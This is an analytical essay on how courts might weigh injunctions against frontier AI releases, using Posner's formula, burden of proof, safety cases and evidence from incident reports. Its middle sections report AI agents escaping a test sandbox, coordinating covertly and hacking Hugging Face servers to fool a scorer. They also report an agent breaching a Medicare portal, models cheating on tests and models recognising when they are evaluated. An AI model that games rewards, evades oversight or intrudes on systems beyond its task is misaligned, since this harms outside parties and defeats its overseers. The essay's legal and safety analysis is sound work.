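A judge who rules before a trial can make two mistakes. He can refuse an order to someone who turns out to be right, or grant one to someone who turns out to be wrong. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute over a contract to distribute surgical staplers, Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago put the choice into a formula. The judge should grant the order if

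*P* × (harm from wrongly refusing) > (1 − *P*) × (harm from wrongly granting)

*P* is the claimant's chance of winning at trial, not the chance of a catastrophe. The judge considers the chance of a catastrophe when estimating the harm from wrongly refusing the claimant's request.

Suppose a challenger has a 40% chance of winning. She wants Heron delayed for 60 days so that an outside laboratory can test its virus safeguards, and this would reduce the chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000, which amounts to 100 expected deaths prevented. US agencies value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million, the harm from wrongly refusing the delay is $1 billion. If the delay would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, the left side of the formula is $400 million and the right side is $300 million. The judge should therefore grant the delay,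 as she should for any chance of winning above one in three.

Suppose the San Francisco plaintiffs ask for a preliminary freeze on all five developers with no end date, and the case takes four years. The freeze costs $100 billion a year and reduces the chance of the same million deaths by 1 in 100, a hundred times as much as the delay. Wrongly refusing the freeze does $100 billion of harm, and wrongly granting it does $400 billion. If the plaintiffs have a 40% chance of winning, the expected harm is $40 billion from refusing the freeze and $240 billion from granting it. They would need a chance of winning above 80% to justify the freeze.

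I chose these numbers for illustration, and others would reverse the results.

Posner didn't expect judges to fill in exact figures. The formula is still useful because each side has to state what harm a mistake would cause.

In cases about catastrophe, the formula oddly counts the deaths on its left side only if the law turns out to forbid the release. If Heron's release is lawful, the formula treats an order against it as pure loss, even if the order would have saved a million people. *Winter* also restricts the formula's use in federal court. The challenger would probably be denied a 60-day delay there because a 1 in 10,000 chance isn't "likely".

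A private claimant may also be unable to afford a court order, because courts usually make claimants put up security to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Few nonprofits could cover a $500 million loss. Judges sometimes ask public-interest groups for only a token amount, but they may be less generous when the possible loss is so large. State attorneys general generally don't have to put up anything.

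### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose Heron's developer has an expert who calculates that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a billion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that such a figure can be much less reassuring than it sounds, because the chance of an error in the expert's argument may be far greater than 1 in a billion. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

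P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The expert has calculated only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if her argument is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is unsound, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe in that case, the second half of the equation comes to 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the expert's figure, so her figure hardly affects the total.

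Good scientists make such errors. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

But a flawed argument for safety doesn't make a disaster likely. The result above depends heavily on the 1 in 100, which might be extremely small for a physics experiment with no plausible way to do harm. The equation can also lower a challenger's estimate. Suppose her expert calculates a 10% risk, but there is an even chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 5%.

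A second argument helps a developer if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the first example falls to about 1 in 90 million. Two arguments that rely on the same tests by the same company are not independent.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point applies most strongly to confident claims that a risk is tiny, such as those made about particle colliders. AI developers seldom make such claims. When a company admits that it can't rule out a dangerous capability, a judge can see without an equation that the risk might be substantial.

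### When the stakes are unlimited

The four-year freeze failed in the earlier example because the catastrophe would kill only a million people. If it would kill all eight billion, wrongly refusing the freeze would cause $800 trillion in harm, and the plaintiffs would need only a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning.

The main objection to letting severity make up for weak proof is that a large enough harm could justify acting on almost no evidence. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in a billion chance of human extinction is an expected loss of $80 million, counting only people alive today, so a fanciful allegation could justify delaying a modest product. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. If a judge counted those too, the expected loss would be $100 trillion, and the same allegation could stop almost anything. Philosophers call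 a related puzzle Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing it over seem worthwhile.

American courts have had some bad experience with this kind of reasoning. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the government's overthrow. It borrowed Judge Learned Hand's test, which weighed the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the loss of free speech. Under this test, a violent revolution was so grave that its improbability hardly mattered. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court protected such advocacy unless it was intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action.

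One reply is to require a claim to meet a minimum of credibility before considering the stakes. The EU court that upheld the ban on Pfizer's antibiotic, for instance, refused to let officials act on conjecture. A challenger would have to explain how Heron could cause the disaster and produce evidence for at least some of the steps. This rules out the mugger, who has no evidence for his promise.

A numerical cut-off can exclude risks that are small for each release but large in total. Suppose courts ignored any risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 per release, and developers released 50 models a year, each with a risk of 1 in 11,000. No single release would reach the cut-off, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 years would be about 9%. A minimum standard of evidence avoids this problem better than a minimum probability, provided the judge considers the combined risk from a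 series of releases as well as the risk from each one.

Another reply is to count catastrophic risks on both sides. A new model might help someone make a virus but also help scientists make a vaccine. The law professor Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every choice carries risk. If extinction is possible with or without the release, its enormous harm counts on both sides, and the judge has to ask whether the release makes extinction more or less likely.

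That is the right comparison, but it also lets a company argue from a remote possibility with enormous stakes, by claiming that any delay might deprive humanity of the one model that would have saved it. The judge should demand the same evidence for this claim as for the one about the virus. The length of the order also matters, because a 60-day delay postpones the vaccine by about 60 days, while publishing dangerous weights is permanent.

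The most useful reply is probably to require less proof for milder orders. Both *Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl* support this approach, since neither the mining company nor the refiners had to stop at once. The table applies Posner's formula to four orders with illustrative costs, again assuming a million deaths at stake and a 40% chance of winning.

| Order | Cost if the order is wrong | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe that would justify it |
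|---|---|---|
| Publish Heron's test results | $1 million | About 1 in 7 million |
| Limit Heron to vetted users for 60 days | $100 million | About 1 in 67,000 |
| Delay Heron completely for 60 days | $500 million | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Freeze five developers for four years | $400 billion | 6 in 100 |

Nobody can measure a difference of 1 in 7 million, so in practice a credible concern would be enough to justify publishing a test result. But publishing the result prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, and a milder order usually removes less of the danger. If the danger comes from the developer's internal use of Heron, limiting access to vetted users won't reduce it. A judge also needs some legal basis for even the mildest order.

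### Making the developer show that its model is safe

Suppose a law forbids releases with a risk above 1 in 1,000, and the evidence on Heron is compatible with anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50. Whichever side has the burden of proof loses, because the challenger can't show that the risk is above the limit and the developer can't show that it is below.

When the challenger has the burden of proof, a developer has a reason to limit its testing, because a test it never runs can't be used against it. Missing tests would count against the developer if it had the burden instead. The developer also has the weights, records and staff to reduce the uncertainty much more easily than an outsider could. These are strong reasons to give the developer the initial burden of proof.

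The usual way to do this is to require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For AI, *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer can make about a model: that it cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable.

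People can prepare a safety case as a paperwork exercise and miss real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had missed the danger. Each safety case therefore needs a reader with the skill and independence to reject a bad argument.

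The burden of proof can also be too heavy. No developer can prove that a model will never contribute to a disaster, so a law that demanded such proof would amount to a ban. OpenAI might now struggle to meet Altman's standard of an "extremely strong case". Tom's Hardware reports that Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and doesn't think the company is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

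Courts rarely shift the burden of proof without help from a legislature. A partial example from the 1970s involved vinyl chloride, which causes cancer in factory workers. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011) describes how a federal appeals court in effect made the industry prove that a strict new limit was unattainable. But the government had already proved that the chemical was dangerous, whereas people dispute whether a new AI model is.

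If a legislature did require developers to prove their models safe, challengers would benefit even before a trial. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a religious group wanted to keep using a hallucinogenic tea in its worship, and a statute required the government to justify restricting that worship. The Supreme Court held that the government had the same burden at the preliminary stage as at trial. By that reasoning, a developer would have to produce its evidence of safety when a challenger asked for an emergency order.

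A legislature could also split the burden, much as nuclear licensing does. The challenger would first have to present a specific and credible concern, such as a jailbreak that gets past Heron's virus safeguards. The developer would then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If outsiders could test the model before its release, this rule would exclude claims like the mugger's without making challengers prove the probability of something that has never happened.

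## What evidence can be brought against a particular model

The developer of a frontier model runs most of the tests on it, keeps the logs and writes the report when something goes wrong. A challenger therefore has to build much of her case from the company's own documents. American courts generally let her use a company's statements against it, but an outsider's report is usually hearsay (a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says), so its author may have to testify.

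### Ratings and system cards

A developer's system card is good evidence of what a model can do and what the company knew at release. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

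That is an admission about Astra's abilities, but a judge can't tell from it what the model will do after its release. The main questions are whether Astra will use those abilities to cause harm and who will have access to it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, describes stronger protections against harmful hacking. Because OpenAI built those protections, a challenger would want someone else to test them too.

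System cards also change. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's system card on 22 September to add results from updated tests, and again a week later to cover a new product. A court may want to know what the company had disclosed by the day of release, so it helps challengers to save a copy that day.

### Tests by outsiders

The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The comparison is more useful than either score, because a judge needs to know how much a new model adds to the danger from existing ones. She should also ask who paid for the test and whether OpenAI could have stopped Irregular from publishing the result.

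In simulations, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government body, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. This result is closer to a measure of the model's tendencies, and it bears directly on the fear that an agent will do damage nobody asked for, though a simulation doesn't show how often that would happen in ordinary use.

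A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at this. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a clean result is very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

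A bad test result can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 test runs across seven models in the summer of 2026. In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with internet access and no filters against misuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers didn't know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. A model that mistakes a real project for a fictional one can still do damage, although its developer could say that it would have behaved better if it had known the project was real.

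The Decoder reports that every frontier model AISI examined tried to cheat on hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. Cheating can inflate a model's score, so the developer could argue that the score overstates the model's hacking abilities. The challenger could then cite the cheating as evidence that the model breaks rules.

### The Hugging Face attack

The best-documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

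OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task with software tools, was supposed to stay in its own sealed-off environment. The set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these problems began leaving one another messages in folder names on Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

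The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

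The warnings listed in OpenAI's report are its most damaging evidence against the company. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, but it resumed hacking tests two days later. It did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July. In a negligence case, these dates would help prove that OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble.

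The report is weaker evidence that any product on sale is dangerous. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that customers' requests go through. OpenAI says those filters would have flagged the test as unsafe. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it also found that the instructions and software setup from its coding product could cut attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate.

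These are OpenAI's own findings, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them, though they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Even if the protections cut the attack rate to 1% of what it was, many attacks may remain when enough people use a model. For example, if one agent in 1,000 attacked an outside system without the protections, one in 100,000 would do so with them, and a product that handled ten million similar tasks a day would produce 100 attacks a day. The real number should be far lower because ordinary tasks rarely resemble an impossible hacking problem, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

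The danger at Hugging Face arose during testing, when the usual protections were off. The attack is therefore much better evidence for an order about how OpenAI tests its models than for an order against releasing one.

### The Medicare portal

A less destructive incident in Australia may be more worrying in one respect, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. This account comes from emails and texts tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline.

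OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible for Medicare that the model had run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

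This episode weakens the argument that agents break into computers only when someone is testing their hacking ability. OpenAI can still answer that the agent lacked the safeguards of its public models. The episode was nowhere near a catastrophe, and a challenger who presented it as one would lose credibility.

OpenAI had internally recorded its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal by 12 August but did not notify Australia until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay when he announced the breach two weeks later, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that neither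 it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

Outsiders therefore see only a selection of incidents and can't calculate how common they are. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but OpenAI's review alone covered "billions" of test and training runs. To assess that figure, a judge would need to know how many runs each company had checked, how it defined an incident and how serious each incident was.

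### From one model to another

American courts generally admit evidence of other accidents if they happened in substantially similar circumstances. They require less similarity when the evidence is used only to show that the defendant knew about a hazard. The Hugging Face attack easily shows that OpenAI knew its agents could escape from a test. To use it as proof that Astra is dangerous, a challenger would have to show that Astra resembles the models involved.

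OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). But its technical report describes a related episode on 19 July, when agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's Artifactory system. The agents ran on an internal model from the same family as Astra. OpenAI stresses that this model differed from Astra in its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

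The cause of earlier models' misbehaviour matters more than whether a new model belongs to the same family. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, which made them more likely to do it again. The earlier incidents would be strong evidence about Astra if its training included the same flawed exercises, but much weaker evidence if OpenAI had removed them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

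A defence lawyer would ask about the conditions under which the investigators worked. They had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could study, which excluded the earlier training incidents and the episode of 19 July, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. There was too much material for them to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The investigators warned that these agents made mistakes and said they could not rule out deliberate deception.

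A court could order OpenAI to hand over the training records under a confidentiality order that protects its trade secrets. A challenger usually gets such documents only after the judge has allowed her case to proceed, which may be long after the release.

### Admissions and opinions

One way to tell an admission of fact from an opinion about probability is to check whether somebody could have observed what it describes. OpenAI's staff could see in the logs that agents had reached Hugging Face's servers, but a 25% chance of disaster is an opinion because nobody has observed it.

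OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledges that, without proper safeguards, agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. This is an admission of fact, because it describes what had just happened. OpenAI also predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. That prediction may help OpenAI, because a release adds less danger if criminals can get something similar elsewhere.

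Dario Amodei's 25% estimate is an opinion, though it is good evidence that he took the danger seriously. In the San Francisco suit, the plaintiffs can generally use it against Anthropic but not against the other four developers, because Amodei doesn't speak for them. The estimate also covers AI as a whole. If the risk were spread evenly over 500 frontier releases, each would carry a chance of about 1 in 1,700. The real risk surely isn't spread evenly, but a judge can't tell from the estimate which release carries most of it.

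Sam Altman has said that training models requires "an extremely strong case" for human control, but that is not an admission that OpenAI lacks one. A challenger could ask OpenAI to produce that case. If OpenAI had nothing in writing, or only a few pages, that would be useful evidence.

Paul Christiano's warning about losing control is closer to what a challenger needs because, unlike Amodei, he was judging one company's current work. But his phrase "a meaningful risk" could mean 1% or 30%, and he had only recently joined OpenAI's board. A challenger could usefully ask him under oath which plans he had read and what was missing from them.

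Anthropic's November securities filing calls for a different kind of caution, because investors can sue a company that sells shares without disclosing an important risk. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a reason to list every serious danger they can think of. A warning in the filing shows that Anthropic knew about the risk, but not that it considered the risk likely. The filing's statement that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe is more specific, and a challenger could check it by asking insurers.

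### What former staff can add

Florida's motion against OpenAI quotes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, he wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". His experience makes the accusation more interesting, but it is still an opinion. At trial, Florida would probably have to call him as a witness, because a former employee's post isn't the company's own statement.

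A former employee is most useful for facts that outsiders can't see, such as a test that managers cancelled or a warning they ignored. She can testify about what she saw before she left but not about a model the company finished afterwards. Whistleblower laws may protect her, depending on her job and what she discloses.

Anonymous accounts are harder to use because a judge can't question an unnamed source. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the German wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A challenger can still use the story to identify which emails to ask for.

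### Forecasts and expert witnesses

Experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events, gave a median of 0.38%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

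Another study by the institute, published in 2025, came closer to what a court needs because it linked the risk to a specific ability. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts expected a model to do so only after 2030, but later testing indicated that one already had by April 2025. This apparent error should make a judge cautious about the 1.5% estimate, which could be too low or too high.

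A court may exclude an expert's percentage estimate of the risk from an AI model. In federal court, the side calling an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other experts accept it. Florida courts follow much the same approach. A percentage based only on an expert's own reasoning about AI would do badly on these questions.

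California's leading case on speculative expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants, whose best annual profit was about $100,000, blamed the university for ruining a clinical trial. Its expert compared the company with the biggest in the industry and estimated that it had lost between $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits. The trial judge excluded the estimate as speculation, and the California Supreme Court upheld that decision. An AI developer would cite this case against any expert who multiplied several guesses together to get a probability of disaster.

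Someone who had repeatedly got past a model's safeguards would have much less trouble than a forecaster, because she could describe her method and let the company's expert repeat it. California also bars experts from relaying disputed facts from other people's reports as true, so a challenger's expert couldn't just recite what Wijk and colleagues found. The challenger would have to call one of them as a witness or rely on OpenAI's version of the findings.

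The investigators' opinions would need the same scrutiny. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get", but described this as a personal view. It carries less weight than the count of 1,200 agents, which comes from the logs.

Federal judges often relax the rules of evidence when considering a preliminary injunction, because the parties have had little time to prepare. That makes it easier for a challenger to have a report considered, but the judge can still give it little weight.

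### A trial in a biology laboratory

Some of the best evidence about biological risk favours the developers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group used the internet alone and the other also used AI models. Both attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code.

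Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole process, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. None of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

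A developer could fairly use this trial to argue that a high score on a biology test doesn't mean a model can enable a beginner to make a virus. But the trial can't prove that AI made no difference. So few people finished that, by a standard calculation, the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who is probably more dangerous.

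The models in the trial were already old when the results appeared, and much stronger ones have come out since. A judge should therefore give the trial considerable weight in a dispute about a model from mid-2025 and much less in one about Astra. A new trial would take months, so a developer that wanted such evidence in time would have to start well before the planned release.

### An imagined challenge to GPT-6 Astra

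Suppose a nonprofit in San Francisco that helps hospitals recover from ransomware learns on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI has rated Astra "Critical". The nonprofit has already moved staff from other work to prepare for AI attacks, so it may be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. The next day, it asks a judge to delay Astra's release for 60 days while an outside laboratory tries to get past its safeguards. The judge has one day to decide, because OpenAI will begin the release on 3 September.

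The nonprofit claims that criminals will use Astra to attack hospitals. It can easily show that the model is capable enough, because OpenAI said when rating it that it can break into many well-protected systems. OpenAI answers that the public won't get the full model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards were designed to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. This suggests that OpenAI set them cautiously, but the number of false alarms doesn't show how many real attacks they would miss.

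OpenAI also argues that criminals will soon have similar tools anyway. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking. The nonprofit can reply that a few months matter a great deal to a hospital that still has to update its software. It can also argue that the release would give criminals something new, because Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's challenges.

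Its other claim is that Astra might attack a hospital's computers without being asked to. On 2 September, the only evidence it had for this was the behaviour of other OpenAI models. Australia didn't announce the Medicare breach until 24 September, and AISI's simulations of Astra itself didn't appear until 28 September.

| Point | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | OpenAI's "Critical" rating | Proved, with the right tools and access |
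| OpenAI knew that its agents could escape from a test | OpenAI's August report | Proved |
| Astra solves more hacking challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular's comparison | Proved for those challenges, if Irregular's testers testify |
| Criminals will get past the public version's safeguards | Jailbreaks of other models | Inferred |
| Criminals will do more damage with Astra than with existing tools | Irregular's comparison, and the lag in open-weight models | Inferred |
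| Astra will attack outside systems without instructions | Other models' behaviour, and from 28 September AISI's simulations | Inferred |
| How often the safeguards fail in months of real use | None before release | Missing |
| Whether Astra's training included the exercises that rewarded bad behaviour | OpenAI's internal records | Missing from the public record |
| The chance that the release causes a catastrophe | Forecasts about AI in general | Missing |

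On this evidence, the judge would probably refuse to delay Astra's release. The nonprofit can prove that the model would be dangerous if misused, but not that people who would misuse it will get access, and it still has to show that the release would break a law. If the judge accepted its legal argument, the nonprofit would have a better chance of getting OpenAI's safeguard tests and the relevant training records, because that order would burden OpenAI far less than a 60-day delay.

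The nonprofit would have a stronger case on 29 September, when it could add AISI's results. By then people would have been using Astra for almost four weeks, but a judge could still order OpenAI to restrict what the model does or who can use it.
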